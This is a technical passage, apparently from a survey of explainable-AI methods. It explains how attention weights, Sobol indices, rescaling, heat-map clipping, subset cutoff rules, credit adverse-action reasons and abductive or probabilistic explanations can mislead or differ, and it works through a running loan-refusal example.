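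Researchers have disputed for years whether attention weights measure influence. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested them in recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads a text in sequence. On film reviews, attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the change in output when a word was removed. Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights of trained networks. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but very different weights that highlighted "was" left the prediction practically unchanged.

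Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence on correlations but not the argument from replaced weights. Jain and Wallace set the attention weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a trained network computes them together with everything else. Finding other weights that give the same prediction therefore does not show that a trained network would use them. Two of the news datasets were also poor tests, because networks that weighted every word equally performed almost as well as networks with learned weights.

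Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make similar predictions to the original network's but with different attention weights. To compare the two sets of weights, they used each to guide a simpler model that processes words one at a time. On film reviews, this model's F1 score was 0.91 with the original weights, 0.86 with equal weights and 0.70 with the alternative weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that a word with a weight of 0.4 influences the output twice as much as one with a weight of 0.2.

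That need not be true. In the formula above, if u_j is very short, token j adds little to the output even with a large weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in BERT, an early transformer. BERT gives large weights to the marker that separates two passages of text, but the marker's vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). These effects largely cancelled, so the marker contributed little.

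The direction of the vectors matters as well. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each weighted vector points in the direction of the layer's output. Their scores also sum to 1, but they can be negative or larger than 1. In an invented example with vectors that are single numbers, the calculation is:

| Token | Attention weight | Vector | Weight × vector | Contribution weight |
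|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Second | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Sum** | **1.0** | | **1.0** | **1.0** |

The first token has the largest attention weight but pushes the output the other way. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in the language model Llama 3.1, the first token of a text often receives much of the attention but contributes very little.

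They also ranked tokens by different scores, deleted them in that order inside four language models, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. The absolute values of contribution weights identified the important tokens best, and raw attention weights did worst. The main test left out the first token and others like it, because deleting them disrupts a model in ways unrelated to their meaning. Contribution weights describe a token's part in one layer's output, and later layers can still change its effect on the final prediction.

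### Shares of variance

Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each feature. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, apply them to photographs by darkening regions at random, by different amounts, and recording the class score. The first-order index of a region is the share of the output's variance that the region causes by itself. The total index adds every interaction that involves the region:

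total index of i = (average variance left when everything except i is fixed) / (total variance)

Both indices lie between 0 and 1. If the features in the two-feature example are switched on and off independently with probability ½, feature 1 causes 70% of the variance by itself, feature 2 causes 22%, and their interaction causes 8%. The total indices are therefore 0.78 and 0.30. They sum to 1.08 because the interaction counts towards both.

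The total index is based on variance, so a region that lowers the class score can have the same index as one that raises it. In a signed variant, Fel and colleagues multiply the total index by the sign of the change in output when only that region is covered. The size and the sign therefore come from different experiments. In the earlier photograph of two Pomeranians, each dog can have a total index of about 0.67, but covering only one of them hardly changes the output, so the sign depends on that small difference. If the difference is exactly zero, the signed score is also zero.

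In the 2021 tests, neither version was always better. On photographs that often contained several kinds of object, the highest signed score fell on the right object slightly more often than the highest unsigned score in three of four comparisons. With one network, the signed score did so 89.8% of the time and the unsigned score 87.7%, but with another the figures were 86.7% and 89.6%. On ImageNet photographs, which usually show one main object, deleting the pixels with the highest unsigned scores reduced the class probability faster than deleting those with the highest signed scores in all four networks. Fel and colleagues suggest that in a crowded photograph, much of the variance can come from covering an object other than the target, and that the sign helps to exclude that other object.

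Dividing by total variance also removes the scale of the output. If every output in the two-feature example were a hundred times smaller, the Sobol indices would be the same.

### Three ways to rescale the loan scores

Analysts often rescale scores to make them easier to read. Three common rules give very different results for the refused loan applicant:

- **Shares of absolute value:** drop the signs and divide by the sum, which is 0.61.
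- **Division by the largest magnitude:** divide by 0.25, the size of the score for debt ratio.
- **Min-max scaling:** subtract the lowest score, −0.25, and divide by the distance between the lowest and the highest, which is 0.40.

| Feature | Original score | Share of absolute value | Divided by largest magnitude | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.10 | 0.16 | −0.40 | 0.375 |
| Debt ratio | −0.25 | 0.41 | −1.00 | 0 |
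| Credit history | +0.15 | 0.25 | +0.60 | 1 |
| Missed payments | −0.08 | 0.13 | −0.32 | 0.425 |
| Number of accounts | +0.03 | 0.05 | +0.12 | 0.70 |
| *A feature with no effect* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |

Min-max scaling is the most misleading here. Debt ratio had the largest effect on the applicant's score but appears as 0, which most readers would take to mean that it had no effect. The number of accounts barely mattered but appears as 0.70, the second-highest value. A feature with no effect would get 0.625. Min-max scaling is less misleading if the lowest score is 0, since it then just divides each score by the largest.

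| Does the rule preserve … | Share of absolute value | Divided by largest magnitude | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| the order from lowest to highest? | No | Yes | Yes |
| the order by size, ignoring signs? | Yes | Yes | No |
| the sign? | No | Yes | No |
| zero? | Yes | Yes | No |
| the sum? | No, always 1 | No | No |
| comparability between inputs? | No | No | No |

Dividing by the largest magnitude loses the least information, and anyone who knows the divisor can recover the original scores. The sum of the rescaled scores varies between applicants. It is −1.00 here because the score for debt ratio, −0.25, equals the total of the applicant's original scores.

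None of the three rules allows comparisons between applicants. Suppose a second applicant also has a score of −0.25 for debt ratio, but a score of −0.50 for credit history. Dividing by the largest magnitude turns the debt score into −1.00 for the first applicant and −0.50 for the second, although debt lowered both credit scores by the same amount. Dividing every applicant's scores by one common number, such as the largest magnitude in the whole dataset, avoids this, but one extreme applicant can then make everyone else's scores look negligible.

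### Heat maps

Heat maps have the same problem, but readers are less likely to notice it because they see colours instead of numbers. Fong and Vedaldi, for example, rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before cutting it at a threshold. This gives every map a pixel at 1, however weakly the network responded.

Suppose a network gives a black image a probability of 0.01 for "cat", one photograph 0.95 and another 0.02. With the black image as the baseline, the Integrated Gradients scores sum to 0.94 for the first photograph and 0.01 for the second. Rescaling each map to a maximum of 1 can produce an equally bright patch in both, although the second patch accounts for almost no change in the probability. If the network did not respond to the photograph, rescaling could turn rounding errors into a bright pattern.

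Clipping makes strong and weak scores harder to tell apart. Software that draws heat maps often clips scores by replacing every score above some limit with the limit itself, so that a few extreme pixels do not leave the rest of the map dark. For pixels that score 0.50, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, dividing by the largest score gives 1, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02. Clipping at 0.05 before dividing gives 1, 1, 0.80 and 0.20, which removes the tenfold difference between the first two pixels. If the limit is the 99th percentile of each image's scores, about 1% of the pixels get the brightest colour in every image, whether the evidence is strong or weak.

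Colour scales can also misplace zero. A scale from blue through white to red should have white at zero, but if it runs from the lowest score to the highest, white falls halfway between them. For the loan scores, the midpoint is −0.05, so a feature that scored −0.02 would appear pale red, as if it had helped the applicant. Limits of equal size on both sides, such as −0.25 and +0.25, keep white at zero. Maps of different images also need the same limits to be comparable, even if some then look almost blank.

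## Turning scores into a subset

Readers often want a short list of features instead of a full vector of scores. To produce one, an analyst needs an ordering of the scores and a rule for where to stop. Analysts use at least five such rules:

- **Fixed cutoff:** keep every feature whose score exceeds a stated number.
- **Top-k:** keep the k features that rank highest, however large or small their scores.
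- **Percentile:** keep a stated percentage of the features, again from the top of the ranking.
- **Share of total magnitude:** add up the absolute scores from the largest down, and stop when they reach a stated share of the total.
- **Margin above uniform importance:** compute each feature's share of the total magnitude, and keep the features whose share exceeds 1/d by a stated margin. With d features, 1/d is the share each would have if all of them mattered equally.

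The top-k and percentile rules fix the size of the subset in advance, so they return features even when none of them matters. A fixed cutoff can return every feature or none, and it depends on the unit of the scores. A score of 0.05 may be large if the output is a probability but negligible if it is a logit. The last two rules do not depend on the unit.

### The loan scores under each rule

The refused applicant's attribution scores were −0.25 for debt ratio, +0.15 for credit history, −0.10 for income, −0.08 for missed payments and +0.03 for number of accounts. The table lists the features chosen under several rules, along with the credit score the model would return if those features kept their real values and the others took average values. The lender approves applications with a credit score of at least 0.45.

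| Rule | Features chosen | Credit score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two by magnitude | Debt ratio, credit history | 0.50 | Approved |
| Top two by signed value | Credit history, number of accounts | 0.78 | Approved |
| Top two adverse scores | Debt ratio, income | 0.25 | Refused |
| Magnitude above 0.05 | All except number of accounts | 0.32 | Refused |
| 80% of total magnitude | Debt ratio, credit history, income | 0.40 | Refused |
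| 20% above uniform importance | Debt ratio, credit history | 0.50 | Approved |

With five features, the top 40% is the top two, so a percentile rule gives one of the first three rows, depending on how the features are ordered.

The two features with the largest scores by magnitude do not support the refusal. Subtracting 0.25 for debt ratio from the average of 0.60 and adding 0.15 for credit history gives 0.50. The subset omits income and missed payments, which together lower the result by 0.18, and includes credit history, which raises it.

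Adding a feature to a subset can also move its result away from the model's decision. Debt ratio alone gives 0.35, which is a refusal and equals the applicant's real score, because the other four features' attribution scores cancel out. Adding credit history changes the refusal to an approval, and then adding income changes it back. These results assume average values for the remaining features. Finding a subset that guarantees the decision for any values of the other features is a separate problem.

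Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a subset can stand for the claim that the prediction depends on the chosen features or the claim that those features are enough to support it. For debt ratio and credit history, the second claim is false and the first only just holds, since resetting both to average raises the score to 0.45, which the lender approves.

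Small changes to a rule can also change the subset. With five features, uniform importance is 20% each, so a cutoff 20% above uniform is 24% and a cutoff 25% above is 25%. Credit history accounts for 24.6% of the total magnitude, so it passes the first cutoff but fails the second. Under the share rule, the top two features cover 66% of the total and the top three cover 82%, so a target of 65% would drop income.

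### From scores to marked words

Researchers often need to turn scores into a rationale, a set of marked words, to compare attributions with human judgement. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) did this for twelve existing attribution methods and compared them with ExpNet, a small network that learns from human rationales to convert attention weights into scores. The three datasets contained film reviews (SST-2), ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) and hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain).

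For the existing methods, Mihaila used this procedure:

1. Rank the tokens by score and drop any with a negative score.
2. Keep the top K, with K set to 3 for SST-2, 15 for CoLA and 9 for HateXplain. If the text has fewer than K tokens, keep them all.
3. Break ties in favour of the token that comes earlier.
4. Convert tokens to words, giving each word the highest score among its parts.

As with the colour values of a pixel, the way token scores are combined affects the result. A word whose two tokens score +0.3 and −0.4 can enter the rationale under the maximum rule, but not if the scores are added. Dropping negative scores can also put some methods at a disadvantage, such as Integrated Gradients, which did best with absolute values in the logic-gate tests.

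Each K was the average number of marked words in that dataset's training examples. Mihaila reports no tests with other values, although K appears to have had a large effect on CoLA. The twelve methods found 88% to 100% of the words that people had marked in CoLA, but only about 20% to 22% of the words the methods selected were correct. At that precision, at most about three of 15 selected words can be correct, so people must have marked only about three words per sentence. Many CoLA sentences are also so short that a K of 15 selects every word. In one example, most of the methods highlighted the full sentence, but people had marked only one word.

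ExpNet marked words with a score of at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring word if there were none, so it did not use K. Its F1 score on CoLA was 0.47, compared with 0.36 for the best of the twelve methods. Some of this lead probably comes from the difference in stopping rules. On a measure that uses the ranking without any cutoff, a few gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain. All of these results measure agreement with people, not faithfulness to the model.

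### How other studies chose their cutoffs

Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, selects features by their margin above uniform importance. The method removes one feature at a time and divides the absolute change in the prediction by the sum of these changes over all features. For the loan model, when each removed feature is replaced by its average, this gives the shares of absolute value used above. A feature counts as important if its share is at least 1.2/d, which is 1.2 times the uniform share.

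Massi tested the method on three artificial datasets whose rules determined which features mattered, and used the same 20% margin for a competing method, INVASE. The argument for the margin is that if all features had equal shares, a cutoff at exactly 1/d would not separate the relevant ones from the rest. This justifies some margin but not 20% in particular, and Massi leaves tests of other margins to future work.

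A more basic limitation is that the rule can never select every feature, because not all features can be above average. If a model uses five features equally, each has a share of 20%, which is below the 24% cutoff, so the rule returns an empty subset. If the table also contained five columns that the model ignored, the cutoff would fall to 12% and the same five features would all pass with their shares still at 20%. Adding irrelevant columns can therefore make a feature count as "important" without changing the model's behaviour.

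*A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) splits the features at a series of percentiles of their signed scores, from 0 to 100, instead of at a single cutoff. At each split, it measures how the model performs without each part. The percentiles are one point apart for images and text. For a table of bank loans with 21 columns, they are about 4.8 points apart, so each step moves one column from one part to the other.

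Combining the results into a single number still requires deciding how much each split counts. The procedure's formula gives a split that keeps the top 10% of features nine times the weight of one that keeps the top 90%, so it favours methods that rank the most useful features at the very top.

Signed percentiles also depend on which output the scores explain. Oliva and Lago-Fernández define a positive score as support for the model's current prediction. For the refused applicant, that prediction is "refuse", so the signs in the loan example reverse, and the top 40% becomes debt ratio and income. The top 80% also includes missed payments and number of accounts, even though number of accounts counted against refusal, because a percentile fixes how many features the rule keeps, whatever their signs.

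*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains a language model's output in terms of the model's internal neurons, using cutoffs at two stages. By default, it keeps a neuron only if its score exceeds 0.5% of the output, which is the sum of the model's five largest logits. It then groups similar neurons, highlights the input tokens with high scores for each group and asks a second language model to describe what these tokens have in common.

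Arora and colleagues used questions about US state capitals to compare two rules for choosing which text to highlight. The top-k rule set the cutoff at the k-th highest score in the whole dataset. The quantile rule set it at the highest percentile, from a list prepared in advance, that left at least k different pieces of text highlighted. If a word such as "Dallas" scores highly in 50 prompts, it can fill 50 of the k places under the top-k rule but counts only once towards k under the quantile rule.

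Arora and colleagues tried both rules with k equal to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. They judged each description by having another model predict the attribution scores from it, then comparing the predictions with the real scores. The quantile rule with k = 1 did best, and they used it in the rest of their work. This directly tests sensitivity to the cutoff, but it selects the highlighting that leads to the best descriptions. Another cutoff might be better for finding every token that affects a neuron. Choosing the best of 20 descriptions instead of the best of 5 also substantially improved the results.

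### Cutting a heat map

On an image, the cutoff determines how large the highlighted region is, and therefore how well it matches an object's outline. The usual measure of this match is intersection over union (IoU), the area the region and the outline share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match has an IoU of 1.

Suppose a bird has a white wing patch that covers 100 pixels. Three cutoffs on the same heat map could give these results:

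| Cutoff | Pixels highlighted | Of these, inside the patch | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 120 | 80 | 0.57 |
| High | 20 | 20 | 0.20 |

The high cutoff highlights only correct pixels but gets the lowest score because it misses most of the patch. A method whose scores concentrate on a few pixels may therefore look poor at one cutoff and good at another.

In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) compared attribution methods on photographs of birds. They used an identification guide from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology to outline, in 300 images, the features that distinguish five similar species. For each method, they tried several cutoffs between 0 and 250 on a scale that ends at 255, and used held-out images to find the one with the best average IoU.

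Choosing a separate cutoff for each method is fairer than using one for all, because their scores have different distributions. But the resulting IoU measures each method at a well-chosen cutoff, and finding that cutoff requires images with outlines. Someone who explains a new classifier without such images may get a much worse match from the same heat map. The comparison also counts only the best-matching map for each feature of the bird, so a method that produces hundreds of maps for one image has more chances of a good match than one that produces ten.

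### Sampling error in a ranking

Methods that rely on random samples, such as KernelSHAP and LIME, can give different scores when run twice on the same input. If two scores are close, their order can change.

For example, the lender might estimate the average applicant's effect on each score from a random sample instead of using the exact averages. Suppose the results for income and missed payments each vary from one sampled applicant to the next with a standard deviation of 0.10, independently of each other. The true scores are −0.10 and −0.08, so the gap is only 0.02. If the errors in the averages are roughly normal, the chance of ranking the two in the wrong order is:

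| Applicants sampled | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 25 | 24% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.2% |

Quadrupling the sample halves the typical error in the gap. The order of debt ratio and income is much more reliable, because their scores differ by 0.15.

This error changes the subset if the analyst wants the top two adverse features, because the boundary then lies between income and missed payments. If the analyst wants the top three, the error changes only the order within the subset. The analyst can respond by choosing a k that ends at a wide gap. Rules based on a share of the total can instead stop at a narrow one. The 80% rule stops between income and missed payments, where the difference in magnitude is smallest among the first four features.

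Certifying a top-k set means showing, with a chosen probability of error, that every selected feature really ranks above every feature left out. The order within the set does not matter. An ordinary significance test on the two scores at the boundary is not enough, because the analyst picks that pair by looking at the same noisy scores and may keep sampling until the gap looks convincing. Both practices raise the error rate above the test's nominal rate, so a valid procedure has to allow for them.

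Goldwasser and Hooker have developed procedures for SHAP and LIME that either check a ranking an analyst has already computed or continue sampling until they can certify the top k features. If two features at the boundary of the top k have the same true score, no amount of sampling can separate them, so an analyst needs a limit on the number of samples and a way to report a tie.

Such a certificate covers only sampling error. It shows that more samples would be unlikely to change the subset, but a different baseline or way of removing features still could.

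### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the law can affect how a lender turns scores into a subset. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons" for the decision. This requirement dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B implements it. The regulation does not fix the number of reasons, but according to its official interpretation, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

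Shanklin and colleagues set out the other requirements. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The notice does not have to explain how or why a factor hurt the application. Lenders may choose their own method of selecting reasons. For example, the official interpretation allows them to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those at or slightly above the passing score.

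These rules still apply to machine learning models, although the guidance on them has changed. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew this guidance in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. In April 2026, it published a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its effects, even without intent. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the notice requirement, the ban on intentional discrimination and the official interpretation they rely on all remain in place.

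Ranking by magnitude would make the refused applicant's notice inaccurate, because it would list credit history, which raised the score, as a reason for refusal. The lender needs to rank only the adverse scores. Even then, a fixed k does not settle which reasons are principal. With k = 2, the notice lists debt ratio and income but omits missed payments, whose score was only 0.02 smaller in magnitude than income's.

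The choice between the regulation's two example methods can also change the notice. Suppose applicants just above the cutoff average 0.47 and tend to have low incomes. Comparing the refused applicant with each group might give:

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Debt ratio | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Credit history | +0.15 | +0.16 |
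| Missed payments | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Number of accounts | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| **Sum** | **−0.25** | **−0.12** |

The two main reasons are debt ratio and income in the first comparison, and debt ratio and missed payments in the second. The applicant's income is low, but so are the incomes of people who narrowly qualified.

Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for selecting reasons with Shapley values, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure has three steps:

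1. Group related columns into factors that the lender can name in a notice, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Compute baseline Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile among these factors. The output is the log-odds of default, so a positive score counts towards refusal.
3. Report the factors with the largest scores.

Shanklin and colleagues examine which of these choices the purpose of the notice can justify, and find good grounds for using an approved reference close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, one of the regulation's examples uses applicants near the passing score, and applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying. The procedure allows such a reference, but the illustration by Nair and colleagues uses a favourable profile at the 75th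 percentile of each column, which may be far from the cutoff.

They consider the treatment of interactions an open question. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley value divides the joint effect equally:

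| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Yet one purpose of these notices is to help people correct errors and improve their applications.

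Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail when either of two factors is enough to produce the effect, like the two Pomeranians in the earlier photograph. If the model adds the penalty of 4 when either factor is bad, and both are bad, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor scores zero. The notice could then omit both, even though together they account for the largest increase in risk. The Shapley value would again give each factor 2. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not propose a replacement rule, but argue that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking should explain why a factor's share of a joint effect should determine whether the applicant is told about it.

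## Finding a subset directly

The refused applicant's top two adverse features, debt ratio and income, produce a refusal when the other three features have average values. They do not guarantee a refusal, because the lender could still approve someone with the same debt ratio and income if the other three features were excellent. Some methods therefore skip the scores and look for a subset of features that does guarantee the prediction.

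### Abductive and contrastive explanations

A subset S is sufficient if every possible input that agrees with x on the features in S gets the same prediction as x. An abductive explanation is a sufficient subset that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. It gives a rule of the form "if these features have these values, the model predicts this class."

A contrastive explanation is instead a set of features whose values can change the predicted class if they change while all others stay the same. Again, no feature in the set is superfluous. Unlike a counterfactual, it doesn't give the features' new values.

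To find these sets for the loan, one has to know how far each column's contribution can move. Suppose the possible contributions are these:

| Feature | Actual contribution | Possible range | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.10 | −0.20 to +0.20 | 0.30 |
| Debt ratio | −0.25 | −0.30 to +0.15 | 0.40 |
| Credit history | +0.15 | −0.10 to +0.20 | 0.05 |
| Missed payments | −0.08 | −0.30 to +0.05 | 0.13 |
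| Number of accounts | +0.03 | −0.05 to +0.05 | 0.02 |

The applicant scores 0.35 and approval starts at 0.45, so the refusal stands as long as the features that are free to vary can add less than 0.10. Credit history and number of accounts can together add at most 0.07, which gives 0.42. Each of the other three features can add more than 0.10 alone, so the only abductive explanation is {income, debt ratio, missed payments}.

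Credit history has the second-largest score by magnitude but is not in the set. The applicant's history counts against refusal and is already close to the best possible, so letting it vary can hardly raise the result. Missed payments has a score about half as large, but it belongs in the set because a clean record would raise the result to 0.48.

The contrastive explanations are {income}, {debt ratio} and {missed payments}, since improving any one of them enough leads to approval. A sufficient subset must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, because otherwise all the features in one of them would be free to change, which could alter the prediction. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that meet this condition. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one feature from every abductive explanation.

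### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, compute an abductive explanation by starting with all features and deleting what they can:

1. Fix every feature at its value in x.
2. Free one feature, and check whether any input that agrees with x on the features still fixed gets a different prediction.
3. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
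4. Do the same for each remaining feature.

In the loan example, freeing income allows a score of 0.65, so income must stay fixed, and so must debt ratio. Freeing credit history allows only 0.40, so it stays free. Also freeing missed payments would allow 0.53, so that feature must stay fixed. Freeing number of accounts instead allows 0.42, so it stays free. One pass is enough because a feature that must be fixed to keep the guarantee must still be fixed after more features are freed.

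The order of deletion can change the result. If approval started at 0.49, deleting missed payments first would leave {income, debt ratio, credit history, number of accounts}, while deleting credit history first would leave {income, debt ratio, missed payments}. Both sets are minimal, meaning that neither can lose a feature, but only the second has the fewest features possible. The first includes credit history, even though it helped the applicant, because the guarantee holds only if the history is no better than it is.

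Each check is a simple sum for the loan but a hard problem for a neural network, because it must cover every possible input. Ignatiev and colleagues translate the network into constraints for a solver. Each ReLU gets a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active, and once those variables are fixed, the rest of the network is linear. The solver then looks for an input that satisfies the constraints and that the network puts in a different class. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that such questions are NP-complete, so no known algorithm can answer all of them quickly.

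The deletion algorithm needs one check per feature, but finding a sufficient subset with the fewest features can take exponentially many checks. Ignatiev and colleagues use a procedure in which each failed candidate yields a counterexample. Any sufficient subset must contain at least one of the features that changed in that counterexample, so the next candidate is the smallest set that contains at least one changed feature from every counterexample so far.

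Both procedures were tested on small networks, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, for 12 tables of 9 to 32 columns. Finding a minimal set usually took under a second, and the set contained 60.5% of the columns on average. The search for the smallest sets ran out of time on three tables. On the other nine, the smallest sets were only slightly smaller than the minimal ones.

Minimal sets were much harder to find for images. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, finding a minimal set took about 53 seconds, and the set kept 64% of the pixels on average. When the algorithm tried to free pixels in order from top left to bottom right, it freed the top of the picture and kept the bottom. The resulting set is logically correct but gives a reader little idea of what makes the digit a 3. Starting with pixels far from the centre gave different sets. Some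 pixels outside a 1 had to stay in the set because filling them in could turn it into a 3.

### How large a network exact methods can handle

When features can substitute for each other, like the two Pomeranians in the earlier photograph, it doesn't work to check each feature separately and free all those that pass.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, avoid this error with a calculation much like the one in the loan table. For each rival class, their method computes a linear upper bound on how far that class's logit can exceed the predicted class's logit. It uses the bound to find the most each pixel could raise this difference, and frees a group of pixels at once if their combined maximum rises fit within the margin for every rival class. It then recomputes the bounds for the smaller problem and tries to free more pixels.

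If the bound guarantees the prediction, so does the network. But the bound can be too cautious, so the result is certainly sufficient but may contain features that an exact solver would free. Boumazouza and colleagues compared this fast version with VeriX+, an exact method, and also used VeriX+ to finish the job. The networks classified handwritten digits or traffic signs:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | Fast version | Fast version, then VeriX+ |
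|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

The fast version can find a smaller set than an exact method because one input can have many minimal sets of different sizes, and the order of the checks determines which one VeriX+ finds. On one of the four networks, the fast version's sets were larger.

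These guarantees cover only small changes. The tests let each pixel change by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs, on a brightness scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Holding a set of 114 pixels fixed therefore guarantees the prediction against slight changes to the other pixels, but larger changes may still alter it. Ignatiev and colleagues let the free pixels take any value, which partly explains why their sets were so much larger.

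Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a small residual network, ResNet-2B, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They believe these are the first formal explanations for a network of this complexity, and they consider it too complex for methods that rely on exact solvers alone. Deeper networks make the bounds looser, so the fast version frees fewer features.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* builds a smaller version of the network, designed so that any subset sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. The subset may be larger than necessary, so the method restores the network's detail in stages, shrinking the subset until it is minimal for the original as well. A surrogate model can be explained instead, but Boumazouza and colleagues point out that the guarantee may then not hold for the original network.

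### Accepting a small chance of error

The loan's guarantee includes missed payments only because of applicants who are nearly perfect in everything else. If a high probability of refusal is good enough, the subset can be smaller. Suppose that the contributions of the free columns are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranges. The chance of refusal is then:

| Features fixed | Chance of refusal |
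|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 83% |
| Debt ratio, credit history | 68% |
| Debt ratio, income | 98% |
| Debt ratio, income, missed payments | 100% |

A probabilistic abductive explanation is a minimal subset for which this chance, called the subset's precision, is at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 95%, {debt ratio, income} qualifies.

The second row shows why such sets are harder to find. Fixing credit history as well as debt ratio lowers the precision, because this applicant's history is better than most. Adding a feature never breaks an exact guarantee, so testing the removal of each feature once is enough to prove that a set is minimal. That test isn't enough when the guarantee is probabilistic, because a set can stop qualifying when any one feature is removed and still contain a much smaller set that qualifies.

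Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, therefore accept a set if removing any one feature would bring its precision below the threshold, without checking all the smaller subsets. In earlier experiments on decision trees, 99.8% of such sets were truly minimal, but they can still be larger than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, a tree with three features, the only abductive explanation contains all three, but the third feature alone has a precision of 70%. With a threshold of 70%, deleting the third feature first leaves the other two, which together have a precision of 75%, and neither of them can then be removed. On binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal values are mostly limited to −1 and 1, allowing some error made the sets one third to two thirds smaller.

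Anchors, a 2018 method from the team that developed LIME, also looks for rules with high precision, but it only needs to run the model. It starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, keeping the most promising candidates. To estimate a rule's precision, it samples altered inputs that satisfy the rule and counts how often the prediction stays the same. It samples more where the estimate is close to the precision threshold, usually 95%. Among the rules that meet it, Anchors selects the one with the largest coverage, the share of inputs the rule applies to.

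An anchor's precision depends on how the method alters inputs, and a rule that meets the precision threshold can still have exceptions that the sample missed. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, stress that an anchor may not be logically sound. Coverage also matters, because a rule about an exact income and an exact debt ratio may be precise but apply to almost nobody. Anchors therefore normally uses ranges for numerical columns.

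Sufficient input subsets, a 2018 method by Carter and colleagues, replaces missing features with a single baseline, such as their average values. It repeatedly removes the feature whose removal weakens the prediction least. Then it starts from the baseline and restores the features, last removed first, until the output passes a chosen threshold. For the loan, restoring debt ratio gives a score of 0.35, which is already a refusal, so the subset is {debt ratio}. This one feature is enough only because the others are held at their averages; three are needed to guarantee a refusal whatever values the others take.

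The method then sets that subset aside and searches the remaining features for another, so it can find several separate reasons for one prediction. In the photograph with two Pomeranians, it could return each dog in turn. It stops when the remaining features together no longer reach the threshold. For the loan, it would stop after {debt ratio}, because the remaining features together give a score of 0.60. It would miss {income, missed payments}, which also gives a refusal, at 0.42, when credit history and number of accounts are left out.

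Searches on images often score a subset of regions both by keeping those regions and by removing them. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) score a subset as the probability of the class when only those regions are visible, plus 1 minus the probability when they are hidden. A greedy search adds regions one at a time. It produces an ordering of the regions rather than a guaranteed subset, and it depends on how the method hides a region. Chen and colleagues use the result during training to penalise a classifier when the most important region lies outside the object a person has outlined.

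### Selectors that learn from a dataset

All these methods run a new search for every input. L2X and INVASE instead train a neural network, called the selector, that takes an input and returns a subset in one pass.

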